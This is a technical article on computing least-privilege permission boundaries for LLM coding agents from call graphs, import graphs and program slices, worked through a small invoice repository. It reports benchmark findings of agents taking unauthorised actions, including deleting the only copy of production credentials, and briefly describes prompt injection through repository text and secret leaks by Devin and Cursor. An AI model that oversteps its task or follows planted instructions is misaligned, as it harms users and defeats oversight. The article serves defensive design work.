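# Permission boundaries for LLM coding agents based on code dependency analysis

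## Why a coding agent's access might be limited by the structure of the code

A permission boundary for a coding agent is the set of files and functions that the agent may read, edit or run for one task, together with the rule that enforces it. Most products today draw this boundary around a folder. Some proposals would narrow it by analysing the program inside the folder. The analysis starts from the function the task concerns and finds the code it depends on and the code that depends on it. The agent can then access only that function and the related code. These proposals take their reason for wanting a small boundary from computer security and their methods for computing one from program analysis.

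A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by calling tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general as models that act for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs it. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to read a file, replace certain lines in a file or run a command. The harness checks the request, executes it and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then produces another call or a final answer.

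This division of labour makes a boundary possible. The model can request any file, but the harness controls whether it is opened. Anthropic says that in its agent, Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt change what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

### What current products allow by default

Claude Code starts with access to the files in the directory where the user launched it. The permission mode determines how freely it may use that access. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, sessions normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, reads and edits inside the working directory skip that review, with the main exception of writes to a few protected paths such as `.git`. Scripted runs and sessions that use an Enterprise plan or an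 API key start in Manual mode, where Claude Code reads without asking but stops before most edits and shell commands.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has two separate controls. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits what Codex can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask first. For folders under version control, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends a preset that lets Codex read files, make edits and run commands in the workspace without asking. Codex still asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network, and `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only. For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode.

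The Codex sandbox also applies to programs that Codex starts, such as test runners and package managers (OpenAI, *Sandbox*). Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools (Anthropic, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*). It is off until the user turns it on, which UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, emphasize.

Most of an agent's work happens inside such a boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewing model examined the other 720 and refused 7. The proportions vary with the use and configuration, but the sandbox always checks where an action takes effect, so it allows an edit to a module of the same project that is unrelated to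 the task.

Users of both products can narrow the default by hand. Claude Code accepts rules that allow or deny reading and editing by path. Codex has permission profiles, still in beta in mid-2026, that mark paths as readable, writable or denied. OpenAI's *Permissions* presents them as a way to apply "least-privilege boundaries". In both products, a rule can't cover anything smaller than a file, such as a single function, and whoever writes the rules has to know in advance which paths the task will need.

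### Least privilege and the repair of one function

The phrase in OpenAI's documentation comes from a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wrote that a system should grant permissions instead of listing exclusions, so that "the default situation is lack of access". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) quotes both passages and argues that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because an agent inherits broad authority over files, credentials and the network once it is installed.

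Suppose a user asks an agent to repair one function that formats dates. The agent has to edit that function. It probably also has to read the functions that the date function calls, read the callers that rely on its output, and run some tests. Permission to edit the whole folder would also cover the login code, build scripts and deployment settings, which would not help with the repair. A deny rule for each sensitive path would remove some of this excess, but the user would still start with full access and remove permissions, an approach that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

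Writing the right list of permissions for each of an agent's tasks is harder than writing one for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app declares its permissions once, because the app has a fixed purpose, and an analyst can inspect the app's code to see whether it needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that neither step carries over to agents. The privileges an agent needs become known only when the user states the task, and they change with the next request. There is also no fixed program to inspect, because the agent decides on its actions as it works.

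Coding is a partial exception because the repository is a fixed program, at least when the task begins. The case for dependency analysis rests on the fact that an analyst can determine which code the date function depends on, even without being able to predict what the agent will do. These dependencies only approximate what the agent needs. It may have good reason to read a design document, or a similar function whose style it should copy, even if the function it is repairing depends on neither.

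### Overreach, planted instructions and disclosure

A tighter boundary is meant to reduce three different dangers, and they call for different restrictions.

The most ordinary reason to limit an agent's access is overreach, where an agent given a harmless request makes harmless-looking changes that nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this most directly. It counts an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from one of a list of sensitive places, such as SSH keys and shell history. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a directory with five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

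The benchmark holds 500 such scenarios. Each contains traps, which are automatic checks that fire when the agent takes a particular unauthorised action. Before admitting a scenario, Qu and colleagues tested it with scripted cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour. They kept it only if an agent could finish the task without springing a trap and if the cautious script sprang fewer traps than the overeager one. They then made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models, logged both shell commands and the agents' internal file operations, and let fixed rules decide each verdict. Three of the models ran in all four products, with these shares of overeager runs:

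| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overreached in about one run in a hundred inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing, and in more than one in four inside Claude Code. OpenHands also completed more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9% for Claude Code, so its lower rate did not come from leaving work unfinished. Changing the harness affected the rate more than changing the model did, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to put the control in the harness.

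Telling the agent its limits in words is a simpler remedy, but the evidence that it works is weaker than the paper's headline suggests. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overreached when the prompt explicitly stated what the user had consented to, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that statement. Sonnet 4.6 still overreached in 3 of the 76 scenarios (3.9%) with the statement, and in 15.8% without it. On the full benchmark, where four other features of the scenarios vary at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, and tests of the individual features found no significant differences.

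The rates also need some discounting. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with the permission gate disabled, so the rates measure what the agents attempt, not what a default installation would allow. A person re-examined 50 runs and found that the automatic rules had missed no overreach, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The models tested are also older than the Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable models that Anthropic now supports.

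The benchmark's larger limitation for code boundaries is that it scores actions on files, credentials and configuration, not how often an agent rewrites a neighbouring function during a repair. A request to tidy a directory also gives a dependency analysis no function to start from. The results show that agents exceed their tasks at worrying rates, but not how much of that excess a boundary computed from code would catch.

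Someone can also cause harm deliberately by planting instructions in text the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Agents read comments, documentation and issue reports, and the model cannot reliably distinguish descriptions of the work from instructions. An attacker who can add a sentence to any of these may be able to redirect the agent. Hegelich and colleagues list repository text, issue trackers and tool descriptions among the inputs that agents accept as if they were inert data. A permission boundary reduces the number of files from which a planted instruction can come and limits what a redirected agent can reach. It does not stop the model from following an instruction planted in a file the task needs.

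An agent can disclose information without editing anything. Whatever it reads enters the model's input, which is usually sent to the company that runs the model. The text can then reappear in a command, a log or a message to an outside server. In their analysis of eleven real attacks, Christodorescu and colleagues classify two on coding agents, the leaking of secrets by Devin and the AgentFlayer attack on Cursor, as violations of both least privilege and secure information flow.

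Limits on editing provide most of the protection against overreach, but they do little to prevent disclosure, which requires limits on reading. Current defaults restrict reading the least. Even Claude Code's cautious Manual mode lets the agent read without asking.

### What the structure of the code can supply

The proposals use a few terms from program analysis. A dependency graph represents a program as a network whose nodes are pieces of code, such as files or functions, and whose edges lead from each piece to the pieces it needs. A call graph is a dependency graph in which the nodes are functions and each edge leads from a function to one it may call. The target is the function or file where the analysis of a task starts, and its dependency closure is everything reachable from it through any number of dependency edges. A program slice contains only the statements that can affect, or be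 affected by, a chosen value at a chosen point, so it may include three lines of a long function and omit the rest.

An analysis of this kind is sound if it includes every call or dependency that can occur when the program runs, even if it also includes some that cannot. It is precise to the extent that it leaves out the ones that cannot. The folder-wide permission of current products is sound for the code in that folder, but only because it excludes nothing there. A list containing only the date function would be as precise as possible, but it would be unsound if that function calls anything.

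If the dependency analysis is imprecise, the agent gets access it does not need, and the dangers above persist to that extent. If the analysis is unsound, it withholds something the task requires. The agent may then be refused access, which is at least visible, or it may finish the repair without having seen a caller that relied on the old behaviour. In the second case, nobody learns of the omission until the program fails.

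Code structure is an attractive basis for limiting an agent's access because a graph computed from the repository exists before the agent's first tool call, and neither the agent's reasoning nor a persuasive comment in a file can change it. If a model chooses its own permissions, a planted instruction that can influence its actions may also influence that choice. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which an attacker can defeat by finding a case in the remaining 1%.

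The permission boundary can change if the code does. An attacker who can commit an extra import can enlarge the dependency closure, and a harness that recomputes the boundary after each of the agent's edits lets the agent change it. The boundary is therefore independent of the attacker and the agent when it is computed once, from code that the user already trusts.

The main difficulty is that the computed structure can be incomplete. Programs look up functions by name while they run, load plug-ins and call code through variables, so an analysis that only reads the source may miss some calls. A harness that treats the computed set of files as final will eventually refuse a file that the repair needs, but granting every request to go beyond the set would again give the agent access to the whole folder.

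## Computing what a task's code depends on

To find the code that a task depends on, a tool builds a graph of the repository and follows its edges from a target, in a chosen direction, until it finds nothing new. It then lists the files containing the functions it found. Following the edges takes about ten lines of code, but deciding which edges exist is much harder, and a mistake there affects every later step.

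### An example repository

Consider a small Python repository for invoices, with 12 functions in 11 files.

| File | Function | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| `billing/invoice.py` | `total` | `line_sum`, `apply_tax`, `audit`, `get_discount`, then a plugin function |
| `billing/invoice.py` | `line_sum` | none |
| `billing/tax.py` | `apply_tax` | `rate_for` |
| `billing/rates.py` | `rate_for` | none |
| `billing/discount.py` | `get_discount` | none (loads a plugin by name) |
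| `ops/audit.py` | `audit` | none |
| `plugins/loyalty.py` | `apply` | `load_customer` |
| `plugins/seasonal.py` | `apply` | none |
| `store/customers.py` | `load_customer` | none |
| `admin/export.py` | `export_all` | `load_customer` |
| `api/routes.py` | `post_invoice` | `total` |
| `tests/test_invoice.py` | `test_total` | `total` |

The discount comes from a plugin. `get_discount` takes the name of a discount scheme, loads the matching file at run time, and returns that file's `apply` function. `total` stores the function in a variable and calls it through that variable. The call doesn't name either plugin, so the static graph has no edge from `total` to the plugins.

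A user asks an agent to fix the rounding in invoice totals.

### Choosing the target

The request doesn't name a function, so someone has to identify `total` as the one it concerns. A developer who knows the code can do this, and a failing `test_total` would also identify it. Otherwise a model has to search for it, and the search is often incomplete. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 105 issues from three Python projects and asked which files the fix would change. They scored answers by F1, which reaches 1 only if the model lists every right file and no wrong one. The model scored 0.199 without access to the repository and 0.677 when it could explore the repository over many turns by running Python code. Codex with a larger model scored 0.751.

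All 105 issues required changes to several files, which is common in newer benchmarks. Fixes touch more than one file for 14% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, and for 86% in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Many tasks therefore need several targets, but this hardly complicates the analysis because the closure of several targets is the union of their separate closures. Choosing a wrong target is a much more serious problem. For example, the closure of `export_all` contains two functions, neither of which is related to rounding.

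If a model chooses the target, instructions planted in what it reads can also influence the boundary, because the model has to read widely before any boundary exists. It would be safer for the harness to ask the user to confirm the target before computing anything from it.

The dependency graph doesn't include everything a task needs. Fattha and colleagues found that every method they tested largely missed newly created files and narrative documentation. New files aren't in the graph because it is built from existing code.

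### Import graphs and call graphs

The simplest useful graph has one node per file and an edge from each file to every file it imports. Import statements usually name what they import, so a tool can read the edges from the source. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) uses Python's own parser to build such a graph for a Python web application. The graph has 71 files and 255 edges, of which 201 are imports. The other edges record that a class in one file inherits from a class in another, or that a file creates an object of a class defined elsewhere.

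A call graph has functions as its nodes, so it can separate two functions that share a file. Suppose the task concerns `line_sum`, a function in `billing/invoice.py` that calls nothing. Its closure in the call graph is that one function, in one file. An import graph has to start from the whole file, which imports the tax, discount and audit files because `total` uses them. The tax file in turn imports the rates file. If each file imports only what its functions call, the import closure has five files instead of one. For `total`, both graphs select the same five files.

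The extra files can still matter to the task. Python runs a module's top-level code when another module imports it, so an error at the top of `billing/tax.py` would stop `line_sum` from working too. Import graphs also don't require working out which function a particular call reaches. But they can give an agent too much access, because one widely shared helper module that imports many others can pull much of a repository into every closure.

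### Deciding which function a call reaches

The call from `apply_tax` to `rate_for` is easy to resolve because it uses the function's name directly. A call such as `x.apply(order)` is harder because which method it calls depends on what `x` refers to at runtime.

Many current tools begin with tree-sitter, a library that parses source code in many languages into syntax trees. A syntax tree shows each function definition and each call, but not which definition a call reaches. Matching calls to definitions by name takes the least computation. For object-oriented code, the simplest rule in Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis* is to select every method whose name and number of arguments match the call. The example repository has two functions named `apply`. If another file called `seasonal.apply(order)`, a tool that matched on names alone would also draw an edge to the loyalty plugin.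 The closure would then follow that false edge to `load_customer`, and the agent would gain access to two files it does not need.

Name matching can also miss edges. If a program stores a function in a variable and calls it through that variable, the name at the call may differ from the function's name. *NoCFG* (2021) describes name-based graphs as both imprecise and unsound for languages such as Python, where programs pass functions as values.

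Class hierarchy analysis uses type declarations to discard some of the candidates. Dean, Grove and Chambers developed it for compilers in *Optimization of Object-Oriented Programs Using Static Class Hierarchy Analysis*. Compilers can produce faster code if they know in advance which method a call will reach, but object-oriented languages normally choose the method at run time from the object's type, which is called dynamic dispatch. The analysis draws an edge from the call to the method in the variable's declared class and in every subclass. In an example from Lund University course slides, class `A` has subclasses `B`, `C` and `D`, and each of the four classes has its own method `g`. A call to `g` on a variable declared as `A` gets four edges.

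This result is sound if the language is strongly and statically typed, but it may be very imprecise. In an example from the same slides, calling `toString` on a variable of type `Object`, Java's most general type, adds an edge to every `toString` method in the program. Python code often declares no types, so the analysis may have no type information to use.

Rapid type analysis removes the classes that the program never uses. It starts from the entry point, finds the reachable methods and notes which classes they create objects of. Only methods of those classes count as possible callees. Each new callee may create objects of further classes, so the analysis repeats until nothing changes. If no reachable code creates a `D`, the edge to `D`'s version of `g` disappears. *Fast static analysis of C++ virtual function calls* (Bacon and Sweeney, 1996) compared three algorithms on seven programs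 of 5,000 to 20,000 lines, and the most precise resolved an average of 71% of the dynamically dispatched calls. *ArkAnalyzer* (2025), a framework for apps on the OpenHarmony operating system, offers class hierarchy analysis and uses rapid type analysis to filter out the extra edges it produces.

A boundary tool has to run rapid type analysis from the program's real entry points and then compute the closure. If it ran the analysis from `total`, it would miss classes whose objects `post_invoice` creates and passes in, and would omit the edges to their methods.

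Points-to analysis goes further and computes, for each variable, the set of objects or functions it may refer to. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a small program in which `foo` takes a function as its parameter `f` and calls it. `main` passes `inc` in one place and `dec` in another, and `foo` sometimes replaces the parameter with `ide`. The analysis copies sets of functions along assignments and arguments until no set grows. The final set for `f` contains `inc`, `dec` and `ide`, so the call in `foo` gets three edges. A tool that matched on names would find no target for this call, because no function is named `f`.

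This method takes the most computation of the four. In a program of size *n*, up to *n* functions can flow into each of *n* variables, and each of these pairs may have to pass along *n* connections, so the upper bound on the time grows as *n*³. The call graph is often a by-product, as *A Relational Static Semantics for Call Graph Construction* (2019) notes, because the analysis discovers calls while it tracks values.

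Analyzing a Python program together with its installed libraries can take too much time or memory to be practical. In *JARVIS*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran PyCG, then the leading tool for Python call graphs, on six applications and their libraries. Each application had at most 5,000 lines of its own code but depended on about 200 libraries. PyCG finished none of them. Four runs passed the 24-hour limit, one ran out of memory and one failed with a recursion error.

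PyCG also ignores the order of statements. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a program stores different collector objects in the same place at different times, and PyCG reports calls to every object's method where only one can be called. Their tool, JARVIS, starts from a chosen function, follows only what that function can reach, and tracks statement order. It took 8.16 seconds on average, with 84% higher precision than PyCG and at least 20% higher recall (the share of real calls that the graph contains).

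JARVIS starts from a single function, which suits a permission boundary because the boundary also has a single starting point. But JARVIS begins with no information about the arguments that function receives, so it may find no target for a method call on one of them. Running rapid type analysis from `total` has a similar drawback.

Building a dependency graph takes a modest amount of time if the tool leaves out the libraries. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built graphs for four Python repositories, in times ranging from 6.8 seconds for 73,000 lines to 133.4 seconds for 367,000 lines. They used PyCG to find the calls and accepted incomplete coverage in exchange for edges they could trust. They describe PyCG as reporting only verifiable relationships, which is hard to reconcile with the false edges that Huang and colleagues found. Incomplete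 coverage is reasonable when the graph is used to give an agent hints, but risky when it is used to set a permission boundary.

### The closure and the worklist

Once the graph exists, the rest is exact. Let *V* be the set of functions and *E* the set of edges, with (*u*, *v*) in *E* if the graph records that *u* may call *v*. The dependency closure of a target *t* is the smallest set *S* that meets two conditions:

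- *t* is in *S*;
- if *u* is in *S* and (*u*, *v*) is in *E*, then *v* is in *S*.

Without the word "smallest", the whole repository would also qualify. A smallest set always exists because if two sets meet both conditions, so does their intersection. The intersection of all the qualifying sets is therefore the smallest one. Møller and Schwartzbach use the same property to show that their analysis has a unique minimal solution.

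A worklist algorithm computes this set. It keeps a list of functions whose callees it has not yet examined:

```
closure(t):
    S = {t}
    W = {t}
    while W is not empty:
        remove any function u from W
        for each edge (u, v) in E:
            if v is not in S:
                add v to S
                add v to W
    return S
```

For `total`, both sets start with only that function. The algorithm removes it from *W* and adds `line_sum`, `apply_tax`, `audit` and `get_discount` to both sets. Of these, only `apply_tax` has an outgoing edge, which leads to `rate_for`, so the algorithm adds that too. `rate_for` calls nothing, so *W* becomes empty and the algorithm stops with six functions.

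The algorithm always ends, because a function enters *W* only when it is added to *S*, and it never leaves *S*, so each function enters *W* at most once. This holds even when functions call each other in a circle, since they are already in *S* when the algorithm reaches them again. When *W* is empty, another pass over the edges would add nothing to *S*, so *S* is a fixed point. *S* contains only functions that one of the two conditions required. The order in which the algorithm takes functions from *W* does not affect the result.

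Computing the closure takes time proportional to the number of functions reached plus the number of edges leading out of them. For `total`, that is six functions and five edges. Even in a large repository, this takes negligible time compared with building the graph, so a harness could build the graph once for each version of the code and compute a new closure for each task.

### Callees and callers

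The closure of `total` follows edges forwards, from a function to its callees, to find the functions an agent needs to understand what `total` does. If an invoice is a cent too high, `apply_tax` may be rounding each tax amount before `total` adds them up, or `rate_for` may be returning a rate with too few digits. Neither cause is visible in `total` itself.

Callers matter because a change to a function can break them. `post_invoice` depends on what `total` returns, so a change to the rounding may break it, and `test_total` may even assert the old, wrong amount. `total` depends on neither, so an agent that read only the callee closure could repair `total` correctly and never learn about either caller.

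*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) gives rules for when an edit spreads in this way. If an edit changes a method's signature (its parameters or return type), the method's callers may need changes, and so may any methods that override it or that it overrides. If the edit changes only the method's body, it stays local unless it affects an object that the callers can access, in which case they may need changes too. Changing a field of a class affects the statements that use the field, the class's constructors, and its parent and child classes.

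Paipuru gives an example of a caller that is hard to find without a graph. The task is to add a logger parameter to the constructor of the `BaseRepository` class. The request points to `base.py`, but another file, `database.py`, creates the repository objects and has to supply the new argument. Although `database.py` shares no words with the request, the graph shows the link in one step because the file imports and instantiates the class.

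A tool can find every direct and indirect caller by running the same worklist on reversed edges, but the result is too large for most repairs because callers of callers soon lead to the program's entry points. Following both callers and callees at every step is even worse. If the target were `apply` in the loyalty plugin, the callee closure would contain `apply` and `load_customer`. Adding the callers of `load_customer` would then bring in `export_all`, an administrative export connected to loyalty discounts only by that shared helper.

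A more moderate rule takes the full callee closure and adds only the target's direct callers. For `total`, this adds `post_invoice` and `test_total`, bringing the set to eight functions. If a repair forces a change in one of those callers, the tool can then add that function's own callers. CodePlan works this way, extending its plan only after each edit.

Finally, the tool replaces each function by the file that contains it. The six functions of the callee closure lie in five files, because `total` and `line_sum` share `billing/invoice.py`:

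- `billing/invoice.py`
- `billing/tax.py`
- `billing/rates.py`
- `billing/discount.py`
- `ops/audit.py`

Adding the files that contain the direct callers, `api/routes.py` and `tests/test_invoice.py`, brings the set to seven of the repository's 11 files. Membership in the set does not determine whether the agent may read, edit or run a file. Converting functions to files also loses precision. If the target were `apply_tax`, its direct caller `total` would add all of `billing/invoice.py`, including `line_sum`. The conversion should at least come last, because a closure computed on files from the start follows the imports of every function in each file.

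### How coding agents already use these graphs

Coding tools have supplied models with dependency graphs since at least 2023 to help find relevant code. *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) describes how Aider, an open-source coding tool, builds a graph in which the nodes are files and the edges are dependencies between them. A ranking algorithm picks the most important definitions, and Aider sends the model as many as fit into a budget, by default 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Permission to edit was separate from this map, since the user still chose by hand which files the model could edit.

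CodePlan uses its graph to decide where the next edit should go. Its input is a first set of edits, such as replacing calls to an outdated logging library. A model makes one of these edits, then CodePlan classifies the change, updates the graph and adds the affected functions to the plan. When the plan is complete, a build or a type checker checks the repository, and any errors start a new plan. In the largest case, a repository of 168 files, 63 initial changes led to 375 further ones.

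Bairi and colleagues tested CodePlan on six repositories with a version of GPT-4, and five passed the final checks. None passed when the model received the same kinds of context but relied on build or type errors to find where to edit next. Six repositories is a small sample, and current models can find much more for themselves. The argument for the graph holds up better than these results. A build reports an error if a function's return type changes, but it can miss changes in behavior, such as the rounding repair or a function that starts returning `False` where it used to return `True`.

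*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin et al., 2026), the broadest recent comparison, suggests that graphs now help mainly with the search. In its experiments, Claude Code, running Haiku 4.5, had one of five searchable maps of a repository: its syntax trees, call graph, import graph, documentation, or all four combined. The agent kept its ordinary tools for reading, editing and running commands. The table shows the success rates for three of the maps, with 152 to 253 tasks in each row.

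| Task | No map | Call graph | Import graph | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty file (in the top ten) | 71.7% | 77.0% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| Repair a program | 49.0% | 46.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Patch a security flaw | 28.9% | 34.3% | 31.9% | 29.5% |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 44.7% | 37.9% | 42.9% | 47.8% |

Sepidband and colleagues ran each task once with each map, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The reduction in token use is clearer: agents with a map used 25% to 39% fewer tokens to find faulty files and 17% to 26% fewer to repair programs, because they opened fewer files. With every map, the most common repair failure was that the agent found the right files but wrote the wrong patch. Neither a better map nor a tighter boundary would have helped in those cases.

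Lin and colleagues instead wrote the graph into the source files as comments that list each function's callers and callees. The comments increased the share of tasks in which Codex's top five functions included every function that the real fix changed, from 83.2% to 85.4% on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. With only callers listed, the share fell to 82.4%, and the agent needed 55.0 tool calls per task instead of 33.7. Listing only callers did no harm in the larger repositories of SWE-bench Verified. The results support including both callers and callees, at least in repositories of moderate size.

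In all these systems, the graph is only information, and the agent may ignore it. Paipuru prompted Claude Code to query the graph before editing, but it made no query in 58% of the runs. It did use the graph on the tasks that depended on hidden links, and there it opened 99.4% of the required files, compared with 76.2% without the graph. Paipuru had chosen those tasks because a graph could reveal the links, so the gap is weak evidence of how much a graph would help in ordinary work. Permission prompts were off throughout, and the agent could open any file, even one outside the graph.

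Commercial products also keep dependency analysis separate from permissions. Claude Code has a tool that finds references and traces call hierarchies through a language server, a program that supplies editors with facts about code. The tool is inactive until the user installs a plugin for the language. The permission rules, which Anthropic documents separately, refer to tool names and paths. If the tool finds that `total` calls `apply_tax`, the agent's permission to edit `billing/tax.py` does not change. Sepidband and colleagues' repair tasks came closest to enforcement, because the harness made the agent query the map once before it read any files. After that query, the agent could read any file.

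Mistakes in a graph are therefore tolerable when the agent uses it only as advice. In one of Sepidband and colleagues' tasks, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep, and the bug was in the driver file `atmel.c`. The driver does not load its firmware through a direct call, so the agent followed the call graph to power-management code instead and never reached the file. Without the graph, the agent searched by keyword and ranked `atmel.c` first. A boundary computed from the same call graph would have denied the agent access to that file.

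## Narrowing the set with program slicing

The closure of `total` contains `audit` because `total` calls it, whether or not that call affects the invoice amount. Program slicing follows individual statements and the values that pass between them, so it can leave out a call that doesn't affect the value in question. For the rounding repair, slicing reduces the set from six functions in five files to five functions in four.

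### What a slice preserves

Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, based the method on how experienced programmers debug. They start from the behaviour that is wrong and ignore code that has nothing to do with it. To do this automatically, a tool needs a slicing criterion, which is a pair (*i*, *V*) of a statement *i* and a set of variables *V*. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, a later journal article of the same name, defines a slice as any executable program that meets two conditions:

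- it results from deleting zero or more statements from the original program;
- whenever the original program halts on an input, the slice also halts, and the variables in *V* take the same sequence of values at *i*.

The whole program always meets both conditions, so every criterion has at least one slice. Smaller slices are more useful, but Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest. Suppose one branch of a program runs arbitrary code that doesn't involve *x* and then sets *x* to 1, while the other branch sets *x* to 2. The smallest slice on the final value of *x* includes the assignment of 1 only if the code before it halts. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore decide whether any piece of code halts, which no algorithm can do. Practical tools compute slices that may contain more statements than necessary.

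Weiser's slices are backward slices, which contain the statements that may affect the criterion. A forward slice contains the statements that the criterion may affect. A programmer needs the backward slice to find the cause of a wrong total and the forward slice to see what else changing a line may affect.

### Slicing the body of `total`

A tool finds a slice by following data dependences and control dependences. A statement has a data dependence on an earlier statement if it uses a value that the earlier one computed. A statement has a control dependence on a condition if it runs only when that condition is true. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, by Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, combines both kinds in one graph, whose nodes are the statements and conditions and whose edges are the dependences between them.

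Suppose `total` has this six-line body, in which line 3 gets the plugin's function from `get_discount` and immediately calls it on `s`:

```
def total(lines, promo, region):
    s = line_sum(lines)             # 1
    n = len(lines)                  # 2
    d = get_discount(promo)(s)      # 3
    t = apply_tax(s - d, region)    # 4
    audit(n)                        # 5
    return t                        # 6
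```

All six lines run on every call, so only data dependences matter here:

| Line | Sets | Uses | Depends on lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s` | `lines` | none |
| 2 | `n` | `lines` | none |
| 3 | `d` | `promo`, `s` | 1 |
| 4 | `t` | `s`, `d`, `region` | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | none | `n` | 2 |
| 6 | none | `t` | 4 |

The criterion is the value of `t` at line 6. The worklist algorithm that computes a closure also computes the slice, but it now moves from each statement to the statements it depends on. Line 6 leads to line 4, which leads to lines 1 and 3. Line 3 leads only to line 1, which is already in the slice, so the algorithm stops with lines 1, 3, 4 and 6. It never reaches line 2 or line 5, because nothing that affects `t` uses `n`.

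The remaining lines call `line_sum`, `get_discount` and `apply_tax`, and `apply_tax` calls `rate_for`. With `total` itself, the set now has five functions in four files, because it no longer includes `ops/audit.py`.

Adding `if n == 0: return 0` after line 2 would bring line 2 into the slice but still leave line 5 out. The later lines would run only for invoices with at least one line item, so they would have a control dependence on the new condition, which uses `n`.

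### Slicing across functions

Slicing a whole program requires a graph that connects its functions. In *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, Horwitz, Reps and Binkley build a system dependence graph. It contains a dependence graph for every function, plus edges that connect each call to the function it calls, each argument to the matching parameter, and each result to the place in the caller that receives it.

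Simple reachability on this graph produces slices that are too large, because a path can enter a function from one call and leave it through another. Suppose a developer slices on the discount that the loyalty plugin's `apply` returns. The discount depends on the record that `load_customer` returns, which depends on the customer number passed to it. `export_all` also passes customer numbers to `load_customer`, so a simple search continues into the administrative export, even though the export doesn't affect the discount. Weiser's algorithm makes this kind of mistake. Horwitz and colleagues give the example of a short program that adds the integers from 1 to 10, where the algorithm returns the entire program for a value that doesn't depend on the running sum.

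Horwitz and colleagues solve the problem by adding edges at each call that link each argument directly to the results it can affect. Their algorithm then makes two passes. The first goes from the criterion up into the callers, using the extra edges to step over other calls. The second goes down into the functions that the first pass stepped over, but never back up into their callers. In the loyalty example, the second pass enters `load_customer` and stops there, so `export_all` stays out of the slice.

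Because of the upward pass, a full backward slice on `t` would also contain the statements in `post_invoice` and `test_total` that compute the arguments of `total`. The count of five functions covers only `total` and the code below it in the call graph. If the tool adds the two direct callers, as it did for the closure, the set has seven functions in six files, compared with the closure's eight functions in seven files.

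Horwitz and colleagues define a slice as the statements that might affect a given value, even if those statements wouldn't run as a program on their own. This definition is enough for a permission boundary because the agent only has to read the statements.

### The assumption about `audit`

The smaller set is correct only if `audit` has no side effect on `t`, for example if it only writes `n` to a log. A tool can check this by computing which variables each function may modify, directly or through the functions it calls. Horwitz and colleagues use these sets of variables to make their slices more precise.

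A side effect could be indirect. If `audit` changed a global rounding setting that `apply_tax` reads, the current invoice would stay the same but the next one would change. An analysis limited to one call of `total` would miss this.

`audit` may also call code that the tool can't analyse, such as a logging library without source code. Weiser's rule is to assume that unavailable code reads and changes every external variable. If `apply_tax` reads any global setting, the tool then has to assume that the library may have changed it. The tool therefore puts `audit` back in the set, which again has six functions in five files.

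Even a correct slice can halt on inputs where the original program runs forever. If `audit` never finishes, `total` never returns, but the sliced version still returns `t`. Weiser's definition permits this because it covers only inputs on which the original program halts. If an agent is investigating why a request hangs, its slice could therefore omit the cause.

### How much of a program a slice leaves out

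The largest relevant study is *An empirical study of static program slice size* (Binkley, Gold and Harman, 2007), which measured every slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under one-third of the program. Slice size increased by 50%, to almost half the program, when the slicer ignored which call a path came from, the mistake that the two-pass algorithm avoids.

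A boundary based on an average slice would thus hide about two-thirds of the code, but in a program of 100,000 lines it would still expose over 30,000, far more than most repairs involve. A closure would already have excluded some of the hidden code, so slicing accounts for only part of the reduction. In the invoice repository, the closure removes six of the 12 functions and the slice removes one more.

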